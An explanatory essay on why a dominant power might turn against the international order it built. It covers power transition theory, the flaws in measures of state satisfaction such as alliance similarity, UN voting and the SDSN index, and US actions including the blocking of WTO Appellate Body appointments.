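# Why a dominant power may reject the international order it built

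## Why power transition theory assumes a satisfied leader

The dominant power in an international system, which much of the literature calls the hegemon, is the state with the most military and economic power. Dominant powers tend to build an international order around themselves: the settled rules, institutions and arrangements that guide relations between states. The United States did so after the Second World War with its alliances, its trading rules and the lending institutions it helped to found.

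Twice this century, scholars have described the United States as trying to overturn parts of the international order it built. *Revising order or challenging the balance of military power* (Cooley, Nexon and Ward, 2019) starts from both episodes. In 2002, the political scientist G. John Ikenberry wrote that the George W. Bush administration, with its doctrine of striking first at possible threats, was acting as a revisionist state, meaning one that tries to change the order, the distribution of power, or both. Donald Trump later campaigned on the claim that the order weakened the United States and that earlier presidents had struck terrible bargains on trade, arms control and alliances. Neither episode fits easily into the main theories of great-power conflict, which associate revisionism with rising states and treat the leading state as the defender of the rules.

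### Organski's pyramid

The assumption is most explicit in power transition theory, which holds that major war is most likely when a dissatisfied rising state catches up with the dominant one. A. F. K. Organski introduced the theory in his 1958 textbook *World Politics*, and he and Jacek Kugler restated it in *The War Ledger* in 1980.

Organski's theory starts from a pyramid of states, with one dominant state at the top. Below it come the great powers, which are its potential rivals, then middle powers that matter in their own regions, then small states. Many other theories of international relations start from anarchy, the absence of any authority above states. According to a University of Hawaii summary of *Power Transitions* (2000), a later book by Ronald Tammen, Kugler and colleagues, the resources that make up power are population, productivity, and political capacity, meaning coherence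 and stability.

States grow at different rates, so their places in the pyramid shift. A rising state gets its opportunity for war at parity. Rauch, in *Beyond Peace and War* (2015), gives the usual convention: parity begins when the weaker state has 80 percent of the stronger one's resources, often measured by gross domestic product. If the leader's economy is 100, the danger starts when the challenger's reaches 80. (Researchers still argue over whether parity is enough or whether the challenger has to overtake.)

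The motive for war comes from dissatisfaction. In this literature, satisfaction is how far a state accepts the existing order and its place in it. A state is dangerous when it is both strong and dissatisfied, because a weak state can do little about an order it hates and a strong state that likes the order has no reason to fight over it. Even a strong, dissatisfied state should wait until parity, since attacking earlier would be disastrous. This reversed the older balance-of-power view, in which parity kept the peace and unequal power threatened it.

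In power transition theory, the rising state's growth starts the transition, and its satisfaction with the international order determines whether the transition ends in war. The leader can try to accommodate the rising state but otherwise has little role.

### Satisfied by definition

Power transition theorists have long treated the dominant power as satisfied by definition, as Rauch observes, on the grounds that it designed the rules and gains the most from them. In international organisations, the leader and its allies often hold a disproportionate share of the votes, so they can get their way without a show of force. The order's norms also lean in the leader's favour. Alastair Iain Johnston, in a 2003 article that Cooley and colleagues quote, found that power transition theorists describe status quo states in the same way, as those that helped design the rules and stand to benefit from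 them.

Assuming a satisfied leader is a reasonable simplification in a theory of when challengers start great wars, at least for the years just after a settlement, when the leader has recently got what it wanted. But dominance can last for generations. Over that time, Rauch argues, an order can develop independently of the leader and drift away from its original design. The leader's interests can also change while the order stays the same, for instance when a new elite takes power. And a leader may accept the present order but object strongly to the one it expects the rising state to build.

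One weakness of the argument from benefit is that power transition theorists have seldom defined the benefits clearly. Even where the leader gains the most, this shows only that it does better than other states under the same rules. A dissatisfied leader compares what it gets now with what it thinks it could get under other rules. Steve Chan, a political scientist and long-standing critic of the theory, has made a related point, which Tom Barber takes up in a 2017 essay for E-International Relations. Theorists accept that a rising state may remain dissatisfied as it gains power, so it is unclear why being the most powerful state should make a leader satisfied.

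### How the usual measures build the assumption in

Data mostly cannot correct the assumption that the leader is satisfied, because the assumption is built into how dissatisfaction is measured. Organski proposed two signs of dissatisfaction: a state has no alliance with the dominant power, and it had no part in creating the order. A leader that built its own order could show neither sign. Later researchers have looked at military build-ups, the similarity of alliances, economic and security coordination, domestic structures and trust. Many of these indicators compare a state with the leader, and Barber concludes in an E-International Relations essay that when the state under study is also the benchmark, satisfaction is the only possible result.

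Alliance similarity makes the problem easy to see. Researchers grade each state's commitments to other countries from 0 (no alliance) to 3 (a defence pact) and then compare two states' lists of grades. One common index is the S-score. In its simplest form, for two states and *n* partner countries, it is

S = 1 − 2 × (sum of the absolute differences between their grades) ÷ (3 × *n*)

Identical lists score 1 and completely opposed lists score −1. In a hypothetical example, Arden is the dominant power, Brill is its ally and Corva is its rival. Each has commitments to the same four smaller countries. Arden later renounces both of its defence pacts, while Brill and Corva leave their commitments unchanged.

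| State | Commitments before | Similarity to Arden before | Commitments after | Similarity to Arden after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arden (dominant power) | 3, 3, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
| Brill (ally) | 3, 2, 0, 1 | 0.67 | 3, 2, 0, 1 | 0.00 |
| Corva (rival) | 0, 1, 3, 0 | −0.33 | 0, 1, 3, 0 | 0.33 |

Before the change, Brill's grades differ from Arden's by 0, 1, 0 and 1. The differences sum to 2, so S is 1 − 4/12, or 0.67. Arden's differences from itself are always zero, so its score would stay at 1, which means perfectly satisfied, even if it abandoned every ally.

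The error also distorts the other rows. Brill has kept all its promises, yet its score falls from 0.67 to 0, so it now looks disaffected. Corva, the old rival, looks more satisfied than Brill. A researcher with only these scores would conclude that Brill, Arden's ally, had turned against the order, when it was Arden that had done so. Barber warns more generally that anyone who equates the leader with the status quo will mistake a quarrel with the leader for a challenge to the system.

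Some measures avoid this defect. Chan, for example, compares how the United States and China act towards the order's own rules and institutions. Researchers can also measure military build-ups in any state, including the leader. But a build-up is poor evidence of a state's attitude to the rules, because a state may arm to defend an order as readily as to overturn it.

### Dissatisfaction with the rules, dissatisfaction with the balance of power

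That ambiguity runs through much of the older work on revisionism. Randall Schweller, a political scientist whose scheme became influential in the 1990s, placed states along a single line according to how much they would sacrifice to change or keep the status quo. The line runs from states that would sacrifice anything for change to states that would sacrifice anything to prevent it. Cooley and colleagues object that we can't learn from a state's position on this line what it is dissatisfied with. The Bush administration wanted to revise parts of the order and also to preserve American primacy, and no single point on the line can sensibly represent both aims.

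One classification divides states into four types by combining their attitude to the international order with their attitude to the distribution of military power.

| Type | Existing order | Distribution of military power |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo | Accepts it | Accepts it |
| Reformist | Wants to change it | Accepts it |
| Positionalist | Accepts it | Wants to change it |
| Revolutionary | Wants to change it | Wants to change it |

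These are ideal types, and real states fall between them. Calling a state "reformist" does not imply approval, since it may want very deep changes, including bad ones. Cooley and colleagues also acknowledge that military capabilities are, strictly speaking, part of an international order, and that they treat them separately because it helps the analysis.

The distribution of power already favours a leading state, so a revisionist leader will usually want to keep that distribution and change the rules. Such a state is a "reformist" dominant power.

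A state may come to want new international rules because an industry or political coalition gains influence at home and finds that the existing rules don't suit its interests or ideology. A state may also want new rules to protect its rank by heading off future shifts in power. Weaker states may want them because they fear a stronger state, and so press for limits on military intervention. That fear hardly applies to the strongest state, but the other two motives can, and they can operate together, as when politicians blame the trading system both for lost factories and for a rival's growth.

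Cooley and colleagues suspect that the Bush and first Trump administrations both leaned this way. Their evidence from the Bush years is the behaviour of American allies. Several opposed the invasion of Iraq in 2003, but none of them armed against the United States or formed a military alliance against it. They may have objected to Washington's treatment of the rules while feeling secure about their own place in the distribution of power. But they may also have found it too expensive to oppose the United States by force, as Robert Pape, a scholar of the allies' "soft" resistance, argued at the time. Because either explanation would account for the allies' behaviour, the episode fits the typology but doesn't really test it. Cooley and colleagues are more tentative about Trump, because his doubts about alliances might also change the distribution of power, at least as European governments see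 it.

### Can the state at the top be revisionist?

Some scholars would reject the category of revisionist leader. Schweller and Xiaoyu Pu argued in 2011 that when one state is far more powerful than all the others, balancing against it is revisionist by definition, because restoring a balance of power means overthrowing the existing structure. Under that definition, the leading state cannot be revisionist. *China's Aspirations and the Clash of Nationalisms in East Asia* (Schweller 2014) also treats the rising challenger as the revisionist. The challenger first voices its dissatisfaction and strips the leader's order of legitimacy, well before any military confrontation.

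Cooley and colleagues answer that the definition works only if the order and the distribution of power are treated as the same thing. If a leader turns against its own order, states that liked the order may build up their own forces, make their security less dependent on the leader, or look elsewhere for what it used to provide. They would be shifting the distribution of power to protect the rules. Under the 2011 definition, these states are the revisionists and the leader is the status quo power, although only the leader is trying to change the rules.

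They caution that some of what looks like revision by a declining leader may be an attempt to shift military power so that it can bargain harder against states that do want new rules. Its aim would then be positionalist, and it could be quite content with the order. Observers will often struggle to tell these aims apart. A leader that threatens to quit an alliance may want to leave, or it may want its allies to spend more on arms. The terms it would settle for are better evidence of its aim than the threat. If the allies spend more and the leader then recommits to the old terms, it was seeking leverage.

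Schweller has also argued the other side, writing in a 2015 paper quoted by Pisciotta (2023) in *Regional and Global Revisionism* that hegemonic powers "are best positioned and most motivated to be revisionist powers". The point about position is hard to dispute, because a leader can offer or withdraw access to its markets and military protection, and few states can risk punishing it.

The point about motive needs more support, because the leader also has a great deal to lose if the order collapses. Part of that support is that rising powers, the states usually expected to challenge the order, often have little motive to do so. Schweller argues, in a passage repeated in The Strategist's *Editors' picks for 2019*, that rising powers are by definition doing better, so many of them have good reason to leave the rules alone. Cooley and colleagues add that a state whose position is improving can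 wait, whereas a state losing ground may take risks before it is too late. They suggest this may explain why Russia seemed more aggressively revisionist than China when they wrote.

The same reasoning gives a declining leader a motive to change the rules, since they have let others catch up. A leader whose advantage is growing would need some other reason to want change, perhaps that it had become strong enough to do without the rules.

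### Revising, retreating and breaking rules

Pisciotta lists American actions that suggest revisionist aims: vetoes in the UN Security Council, NATO's eastward expansion, withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Paris climate agreement, and the pre-emptive attack on Iraq. She takes them to show how hard it is to decide whether American policy is defensive or offensive. They also show how loosely people use the word "revisionist", since the UN Charter grants the veto and the United States left the missile treaty through the treaty's own withdrawal clause. The attack on Iraq was different, because the doctrine behind it amounted to a claim that the rules on the use of force should change.

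Revising an order means trying to replace its rules. Revision comes in degrees, and Schweller proposes judging it by how much a state wants to change, what it wants to change (norms, territory or prestige), how much risk it will accept, and whether it uses peaceful or violent means.

Breaking a single rule falls well short of this. A government that breaks a rule can deny doing so or plead special circumstances, and either way it concedes that the rule still stands. Barber's E-International Relations essay describes American dissatisfaction before Trump as similarly limited, directed at particular incidents or secondary parts of the order. A violation starts to look like revision when the government defends its conduct as what the rule should always have been.

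A leader can also retreat, meaning that it stops maintaining an order without trying to install a new one. Rauch explains the difference with a variable he calls "will to power", which covers how active a state is abroad, whether it has its own project for the order, and what means it will use, including force. A dissatisfied leader that keeps its will to power may try to remake the order, while one that has lost it adopts what Rauch calls a "leave me alone" attitude. A leader may also tire of defending an order it still likes and stop doing so.

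This makes withdrawal from an agreement ambiguous. Kai He and colleagues, whose 2021 scheme Pisciotta adopts, list exit as one of four diplomatic strategies for revising the order, along with reforming an institution, obstructing it from inside and setting up a competitor. Pisciotta's example of exit is the American withdrawal from the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among Pacific countries. But a leader in retreat also leaves agreements, and the two kinds of exit look identical at the time. They differ in whether the government later goes back to its former partners to demand new terms.

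## Measuring a dominant power's support for its own order

A dominant power always looks satisfied with the international order if it is its own benchmark, so researchers have to compare it with something else. Some have used the order's texts, such as treaties and court rulings, and others have used the conduct of the UN's other members. The dominant power's score can fall on either standard.

In *Discerning states' revisionist and status-quo orientations*, Chan, Hu and He (2019) compared the behavior of the United States and China over time using the same three kinds of evidence: official policy statements, participation in international institutions and agreements, and votes in the United Nations. According to a seminar abstract published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, they objected that analysts usually study China without comparing its conduct with that of other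 states. They concluded that the evidence contradicts the conventional view that the rising power is revisionist and the leading power is committed to defending the order. The academic blog Duck of Minerva summarizes the finding as showing that the United States looks quite revisionist, at least compared with China.

Official statements are probably the weakest of the three kinds of evidence, since a government that wants to change the rules may still find it useful to praise them. Participation and votes at least record what governments did. The Sustainable Development Solutions Network, a research network linked to the UN, collects much of this evidence in a yearly index. In the 2026 edition, *Countries' Support for UN-Based Multilateralism*, the average state scores 65 out of 100 and the United States ranks last of 193. The ranking combines six indicators, some of which are much better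 evidence of a state's attitude than others.

### Treaties and memberships

SDSN counts how many of 60 major UN treaties each state has ratified. It ignores signatures because only ratification makes a treaty binding. China, for instance, has signed but not ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, as a speaker notes in Georgetown University's *The United Nations in China's Foreign Policy*. The median state has ratified 85 percent of the 60. The United States is one of ten states that have ratified less than 60 percent. It is also the only UN member that has not ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child, as the Chinese state newspaper China Daily often points out.

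If a state renounces a treaty it had ratified, that is fairly good evidence that its attitude has changed. A low total of ratified treaties is harder to interpret. American treaties need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 senators can block one that the president has signed and most of the country supports. The total therefore reflects the US Constitution as well as American attitudes. It also changes too slowly to show a change in attitude within one presidency.

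A high number of ratified treaties can mislead too. Russia has ratified the UN Charter, which forbids taking territory by force, but it invaded Ukraine anyway. A government that intends to keep its promises may ratify fewer treaties than one that does not.

Counting a state's memberships of international organisations has a similar weakness, because it gives every organisation the same weight. SDSN checks 24 bodies, including all the UN's specialised agencies and the World Trade Organization, and the median state belongs to every one. The United States is a clear outlier, and IISD's *SDSN Report Confirms Strong Global Commitment to SDGs Despite Headwinds* notes that it withdrew from more than 60 international organisations in January 2026. But a simple count treats leaving the UN's industrial development agency as equal to leaving the World Health Organization. France left the industrial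 development agency in 2014, and hardly anyone took that for an attack on the international order.

Counting a state's memberships also misses what it builds outside existing institutions. In *Is China Building a Rival International Order and How Would We Know?*, Stephen and Scherzinger (2026) compiled a list of 93 institutions that China helped found between 1990 and 2024. They found that a China-built order is emerging, still mostly regional but expanding in trade, finance and security. They also found that China and the United States had stopped founding institutions together. China has done this without leaving the established order, so a membership count would suggest that it is content with that order.

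### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly adopts most of its resolutions without a vote. In 2024 only 95 of 342 drafts needed one, according to State Department figures that the Jewish Virtual Library reproduces. Researchers use the recorded votes to calculate how often each state sided with the majority. Between 2021 and 2025 the median state did so 76 percent of the time and the United States 23 percent. In 2025 the American figure was about 5 percent. News Arena's *US voted against 90 pc UN resolutions in 2025* (2026) cites a Japanese report that the United States opposed 90 percent of the resolutions that passed by vote that year.

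SDSN's totals also allow a rough estimate for the years before 2025. It counted 550 recorded votes from 2021 to 2025, 192 of them in 2025. If 23 percent is the share of all 550 votes in which the United States sided with the majority, the rate for 2021 to 2024 was about 33 percent. If it is the average of the five yearly rates, the earlier rate was about 28 percent. Under either reading, the United States sided with the majority in roughly three votes out of ten before 2025 and one in twenty in 2025.

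Part of that fall comes from a change in what the Assembly voted on. Judging by the figures, the number of recorded votes roughly doubled in 2025, from about 90 a year. A resolution goes to a vote when a state blocks consensus. On texts about sustainable development, often only two or three states voted no, and Argentina and the United States did so almost every time. The United States was probably objecting to many texts that would once have passed by consensus. That is a real change in its conduct, but it also means that the percentages for 2024 and 2025 cover different sets of resolutions.

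Leaving out resolutions adopted by consensus can greatly change a state's agreement rate with the United States. In 2005 Nepal voted with the United States 12 times and against it 66 times, an agreement rate of 15.4 percent. When the State Department's *Voting Practices in the United Nations* added that year's 183 consensus resolutions, the rate rose to 74.5 percent. The choice of topics also matters. The State Department report for 2024 notes that resolutions about Israel made up about 16 percent of those adopted by vote, enough that opposing them significantly changes a state's agreement rate with the United States.

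A more basic problem is that the majority's opinion is not the same thing as the order. The majority position is "yes" 98 percent of the time, so the score is close to a count of how often a state votes yes. Russia sided with the majority in around two-thirds of votes between 2021 and 2025, about as often as Germany, France and the United Kingdom, even though it spent most of that period trying to conquer part of a neighbouring country. A measure that scores Russia and Germany about the same in those years misses something important about the order.

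Majorities can also change while the rule stays the same. *Behind the Ballots and the Bluster* (2026), from the Dutch international relations institute Clingendael, found that 141 states voted for pro-Ukrainian resolutions just after the 2022 invasion but only 79 did in December 2025, though the ban on conquest remained in force. The more telling American vote on Ukraine came in February 2025, when the United States sided with Russia in the General Assembly and refused to blame it for the invasion, as Fortune (2025) reported. A vote count gives that vote the same weight as the one on a September 2026 resolution on replacing the Mercator world map, which, according to allAfrica (2026), only the United States opposed.

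Votes from 2026 suggest that the American position has changed little since 2025, though a full count has to wait until the end of the year. In July the Assembly approved a declaration on urban development by 148 votes to 2, with only the United States and Israel against, according to Xinhua's *U.S., Israel vote against almost universally accepted UN resolution* (2026). Other states did shift on the yearly resolution against the American embargo on Cuba. It passed in October by 130 to 17, with 25 abstentions, compared with 165 to 7, with 12 abstentions, the year before, according to Global Issues' *Backing for UN call to end Cuba embargo falls to 20-year low* (2026).

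Recorded votes also leave out the bargaining over a resolution's text. Human Rights Watch's *US Tries but Fails to Dilute UN Human Rights Resolutions* (November 2026) described a concerted American effort to weaken drafts that mentioned women's rights, sexual orientation, gender identity or the International Criminal Court. If the effort had succeeded, the United States might have voted for the weakened texts, and its score would have risen because it had changed the rules.

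### Estimating positions from repeated votes

A drop in two states' agreement rate does not show which of them changed position. Suppose Arden and Brill, the leader and the ally in the earlier example, vote alike on 8 of 10 resolutions one year and 5 of 10 the next, and six of the resolutions are the same in both years. If Brill votes as before on all six but Arden reverses its vote on three of them, Arden has changed position.

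Political scientists build this reasoning into a statistical model that gives every state an "ideal point", a position on a line, much as others place members of the US Congress between liberal and conservative. In a simple version, the chance that a state votes yes on a resolution is

P(yes) = Φ(*a* − *b* × *θ*)

Here *θ* is the state's ideal point in that year, *a* reflects how easy the resolution is to support, and *b* reflects how sharply it divides states. Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. If *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, a state at −1 has an 84 percent chance of voting yes and a state at 1 has a 16 percent chance. A second cut-off, higher than *a*, separates abstentions from no votes. The researcher estimates the values that best fit all the votes cast. When the same resolution comes back a year later, the researcher keeps its *a* and *b* fixed, and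 so attributes any change in a state's vote to the state.

Erik Voeten, who maintains a widely used database of these estimates, applied the method to 2025 in Good Authority's *The world isn't moving away from the U.S.* (2026). He found that the United States had changed 12 votes on repeated resolutions, its highest number in any year, compared with 4 in 2018 and 3 in 2019. Of the other countries, 104, including the main American allies, had changed none, and most of the rest had changed one or two. The Guardian had taken falling agreement with Washington as a sign that the world was moving towards China.

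Voeten remarks that the American record is now so unusual that the model would push the country "into outer space". This happens because, once a state votes no on nearly everything, its votes contain little information about how far out it is. With the second cut-off at 1 in the example above, a state at 3 votes no about 98 percent of the time and a state at 5 practically always, so a few votes determine which position the model estimates. The 12 reversals, which can be counted without a model, are therefore better evidence than the estimated distance.

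Even so, an ideal point is only a state's position relative to other voters on whatever disagreement most divides the Assembly. A state can move far on this scale because it dislikes the word "gender" in a text on city planning, which was one of the American objections in July 2026.

### Vetoes, unpaid dues and court rulings

Steve Chan had earlier proposed looking at the Security Council instead. In *On States' Status-Quo and Revisionist Dispositions* (2015), he argued that the Council is best placed to speak for the international order, and that a permanent member that vetoes a resolution shows it is willing to defy the majority there. By that standard, China was no further outside the international community than the United States. China had cast 16 vetoes by 2020, the fewest of the five permanent members, though Brookings (2020) noted that it was using them more often.

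The measure works best when the draft restates an accepted rule and a single member blocks it. But a veto can also protect an existing arrangement from a majority or a powerful state that wants to replace it. On 30 October 2026 the Council voted on an American draft that endorsed autonomy for Western Sahara under Moroccan sovereignty and would have ended a peacekeeping mission set up to help prepare a referendum there. Russia vetoed it. Lederer (2026) reports in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* that a Russian draft to extend the mission for a year then got 3 votes in favour, 1 against and 11 abstentions. A draft needs nine votes to pass, so the United States did not need to use its veto.

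A veto count for that day shows one for Russia and none for the United States, although the American draft would have dropped the referendum. Neither draft passed, so the mission's mandate ran out the next day. Six weeks earlier, Russia and China had vetoed an American draft to extend UN monitoring of sanctions on Iran, which had 11 votes in favour (Massoud 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*). That veto fits Chan's reading much better. Veto counts also leave out drafts that nobody puts forward because a veto is certain.

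Unpaid UN dues don't always signal disaffection. SDSN gives a state 100 points for each year it pays in full and on time, 66 for a short delay, 33 for a long one and 0 for extreme arrears. It ignores the amount because the UN already sets each bill according to ability to pay. But Afghanistan, Venezuela and São Tomé and Príncipe were in extreme arrears from 2023 to 2025, and poverty or crisis explains that better than hostility to the UN.

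American payments to the UN are hard to interpret for a different reason. Congress has capped them and attached conditions to press for management reform, according to the State Department's Office of Inspector General (OIG). A state that withholds money to get a better-run UN presumably wants to stay in it. As with a threat to leave an alliance, the useful evidence is what the state does after it gets what it asked for, which here means whether it pays once the UN reforms.

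Compliance with court rulings should be the most direct test, since a court has already decided what the rule requires. Researchers can count the judgments against a state and how many of them it carries out. Great powers have a poor record of compliance. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had unlawfully used force against Nicaragua, and the United States vetoed a draft Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. In 2016 an arbitral tribunal rejected much of China's claim to the South China Sea, and China declared the ruling void.

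But a state can avoid adverse rulings by staying out of court. The United States withdrew its general consent to the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction during the Nicaragua dispute. No state could have brought a case like the South China Sea one against it either, because it has never ratified the Convention on the Law of the Sea, under which that tribunal sat. China joined the convention, lost the case and refused to comply, so it has a violation on its record, while the United States has none under that convention because it never accepted the obligation.

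### Chan's case that the leader is the revisionist

*Contesting Revisionism* (Chan, Feng and colleagues, 2021) treats revisionism as a motive and argues that scholars have used the idea constantly but examined it very little. The indicators measure only conduct, so motive has to be inferred from them.

Chan's *Challenging the liberal order* (2021) separates the international order from the distribution of power, as Cooley and colleagues do, and argues that a leading state can turn against the institutions it did most to create. On his reading, China became less revisionist while its power grew, and the United States became more revisionist, especially under the first Trump administration. He also concludes that the main pressure on the liberal order has come from domestic sources in the West rather than from China.

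If that is right, growing power does not by itself make a state revisionist. But the comparison of trends is skewed because the two countries started from different positions. The People's Republic took China's UN seat only in 1971 and had few memberships or treaties to begin with, so for decades it could hardly move except towards the order. The United States was a founder and already belonged to most of the main institutions, so it had more room to move away. China's rising totals partly reflect its late start. The American reversals are easier to interpret, because the United States gave up positions it had once chosen.

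None of these indicators directly measures a claim on another state's territory. In *Questioning the Question* (Fulcrum, 2026), Sophie Wushuang Yi applies Chan's argument to American conduct up to January 2026, and much of her evidence concerns such claims, including the demand for Greenland.

### Whose order, and whose rules

*Whose Revisionism, Which International Order?* (Kustermans, de Carvalho and Beaumont, 2023) treats an international order as a social structure, with shared ideas about which ends states may pursue and which means they may use. On this view, conduct is revisionist only if it breaks those rules or if others see it that way, which makes support for an order difficult to measure even with better data. The paper calls revisionism "competitive" when a state uses illegitimate means, "creative" when it pursues illegitimate ends, and "revolutionary" when it does both.

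The same conduct can count as revisionist in one order and normal in another. Chinese foreign policy looks more revisionist if the established order is the liberal one, with its commitments to open markets and individual rights, than if the order is mainly a set of rules for coexistence between sovereign states. Even the use of force is not a sure sign of revisionism, since war could be an accepted tool of policy in some orders. Kustermans and his co-authors also ask whether only the dominant countries get to define the order, or all its members, including the weak ones.

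Their objection applies directly to the SDSN index, which marks states down for imposing sanctions without the Security Council's approval. The United States imposes by far the most, followed by European countries. Several UN resolutions call such sanctions contrary to international law, but in July 2026 the American representative called sanctions "a vital, legitimate tool of foreign policy and national security". The legitimacy of these sanctions is therefore disputed, and the index's scoring reflects one side's view. The index also marks states down for military spending, although, as Kustermans and colleagues point out, no general rule forbids states from arming themselves.

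In Stanford APARC's *Problems with Revisionism*, Oriana Skylar Mastro argues that scholars tend to treat revisionist intentions as bad, although the United States was revisionist after the Second World War, when it set up the present network of institutions.

The objection weakens rankings that combine everything into one number more than it weakens comparisons of one state with its own past. When the United States reverses its vote on a resolution it used to support, its position has changed, however one defines the order. Whether the change amounts to revisionism still depends on the rule at stake, so a researcher should name the rule before counting anything. Judged by the rule at stake, the February 2025 vote on Ukraine deserves far more attention than the one on the world map.

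### How new the American position is

Much of what lowers the American score is long-standing. Jeffrey Sachs and Guillaume Lafortune, who created the SDSN index, wrote in Impakter in September 2024 that the United States already ranked last and had ratified only three of the nine core UN human rights treaties. Joe Biden, who openly championed alliances and international institutions, was president at the time. SDSN also finds that other countries' agreement with the United States has declined in every region since the UN's early years, and that the decline accelerated in several regions in the 1980s.

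The first Trump administration changed less than its reputation suggests. In 2017 other countries voted with the United States at the United Nations 31 percent of the time, 10 points less than in 2016. Politicsweb's *Nikki Haley names and shames South Africa for UN voting* (2018) records that the American mission called this rate near the historical average, though it was complaining about it. The Biden administration later reversed five of the seven votes that the United States had switched in 2018 and 2019.

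*Two Ways Trump May Attack the UN*, published by IGCC, a University of California institute that studies Assembly voting, had described the United States as less isolated there than people generally believe, with its dissent concentrated on topics such as Israel. In 2025 that dissent spread to rural poverty and development aid, and agreement with the United States fell to 20 percent or less in every region. The United States then went beyond dissenting votes with its withdrawals in January 2026.

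Until 2025, the United States was always reluctant to bind itself by treaty and often voted alone, but it continued to fund and take part in most of the order's institutions. It broke with this pattern in 2025, and the break is clearest in measures that compare the United States with its own earlier conduct.

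## What the United States has changed since 2017

A dominant power can act against its own rules in several ways, most of which leave its membership intact. It can demand reform, withhold money, block appointments, disobey particular rules, withdraw, or found a rival body. These are listed roughly from mildest to strongest, but the damage depends on the institution. The United States disabled the appeals court of the World Trade Organization (WTO) by blocking the appointment of judges, and few of its withdrawals have had as large an effect.

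### The methods

A demand for reform works when the other members would rather change a rule than lose the leading country. The Universal Postal Union sets what national postal services pay each other to deliver foreign mail, and its old rates let Chinese sellers send small parcels to American buyers very cheaply. In October 2018 the first Trump administration gave a year's notice that the United States would leave. In September 2019 the members agreed to let it set its own rates from July 2020, and the United States stayed because it had the better terms it wanted.

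A dominant power can also withhold money, which hurts because it usually pays the largest share. By the late 1990s the United States owed the United Nations more than a billion dollars. A 1999 law offered $926 million in stages if the UN met certain conditions, including a smaller American share of the regular budget. In December 2000 the General Assembly lowered the ceiling on that share from 25 to 22 percent, and Congress then released most of the money. The arrears later grew again, partly because Congress kept its own cap on peacekeeping payments.

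Selective non-compliance means following most rules but refusing to follow a few. Other states can do little about it, because the usual penalty in trade law is retaliation, and a small economy that taxes American goods mostly hurts itself. In December 2022 WTO panels found that the first Trump administration's tariffs on steel and aluminium broke trade rules. The Biden administration replied that the WTO should not judge American national security, and it kept the tariffs. In other disputes the United States at least reports on its compliance. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) records that the United States presented a status report in November 2026 on a steel duties case it had lost in 2001.

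Withdrawal is usually lawful, since most treaties have an exit clause. The clause typically requires a year's notice, during which the state is still a member and a new government can cancel the withdrawal. Trump gave notice to the World Health Organization (WHO) in 2020, and Joe Biden cancelled it on his first day in office. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, at the end of 1984, rejoined in 2003, left again at the end of 2018 and rejoined in 2023.

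A dominant power that founds a rival body can make the old one worthless to everyone else. The best-documented American case is the founding of the WTO. Until 1995 world trade ran under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), and many developing countries had declined to sign its optional codes. The United States and the European Community required countries joining the new organisation to accept its agreements as a single package, including rules on patents that many poorer countries disliked. The two then withdrew from GATT. A country that refused the package would have lost its guaranteed access to the world's two largest markets, so nearly all accepted.

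A more recent candidate is the Board of Peace, which Trump launched in January 2026 with himself as chairman. The UN Security Council had endorsed the board for Gaza two months earlier, but the board's charter does not mention Gaza and gives it a general peace-building role.

### How the United States disabled the Appellate Body

Under GATT, any member, including the loser, could block a ruling in a trade dispute. The US Congress complained about this when it pushed for binding rulings at the WTO, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The WTO’s Appellate Body Loses Its Quorum* (2019). At the WTO, a panel hears each dispute first. The losing side could then appeal to the Appellate Body, which had seven members serving four-year terms, three of whom heard each case. A ruling takes effect unless every WTO member, including the winner, agrees to reject it.

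Appointing judges to the WTO's appeals court requires consensus, which in WTO practice means that no member present formally objects, according to JURIST's *US blockage of judges disables World Trade Organization appeals court* (2019). The founders therefore left each state able to veto judges, although they had removed its veto over rulings.

In May 2016 the Obama administration used its veto over appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body to deny a second term to Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean member, citing "abstract discussions" in his opinions. It later let the WTO fill his seat. The first Trump administration blocked both reappointments and new appointments as terms ran out. From October 2018 the body had three members, the minimum needed to hear an appeal. On 10 December 2019 the terms of Ujal Singh Bhatia of India and Thomas Graham of the United States ended, leaving only Hong Zhao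 of China. Her term ended in November 2020 (Better Farming, *The actions of American representatives handicap the functioning of the WTO*), and the body has been empty since.

American officials gave several reasons for blocking appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body. According to *United States Continues to Block New Appellate Body Members* (2019), a leading one was that members whose terms had expired kept serving on appeals they had already begun. The broader complaint was that the judges were making law. Under the dispute rules, rulings cannot add to or diminish the rights of WTO members, and the United States argued that the body's rulings had done so in cases on subsidies, import duties and product standards. It also objected that the body missed its 90-day deadline and treated its own past rulings as precedents. Some other WTO members shared some of these concerns. But the same rules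 let the judges clarify the agreements, and it is hard to apply a vague text without deciding what it means.

The complaint makes it hard to classify the United States as revisionist, because a government that accuses a court of departing from a treaty is presenting itself as a defender of the original rules. The American response to a proposed settlement is better evidence. In October 2019 David Walker, New Zealand's ambassador, proposed a text that reaffirmed the 90-day deadline and the ban on adding to members' rights. The United States rejected it, along with the other reform proposals of the time. The Congressional Research Service added that the American trade office apparently favoured a return to the GATT system, in which a loser could block a ruling. If so, the administration wanted to change the rule itself, and proper enforcement would not have satisfied it.

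WTO panels still hear cases, but a government that loses can now appeal to a court with no judges, which trade lawyers call appealing "into the void". The WTO cannot adopt the panel's report while the appeal is pending, so the winner cannot get permission to retaliate. The Biden administration appealed the steel rulings this way in January 2023. The lack of judges has also worked against the United States, by freezing the European Union's appeal of a ruling on Airbus subsidies that had favored the United States.

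The United States gave up very little by blocking appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body. It gave no notice, needed no vote in Congress and kept its right to bring cases. In November 2019, 117 members asked for the 29th time to start filling the seats, China Daily reported. On 24 November 2026, Colombia made the request for the 102nd time, on behalf of 132 members. The United States refused again, saying it had identified 56 examples of overreach between 2000 and 2019. The Biden administration had also refused throughout its four years, so both parties have followed this policy.

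### The exits of the second Trump administration

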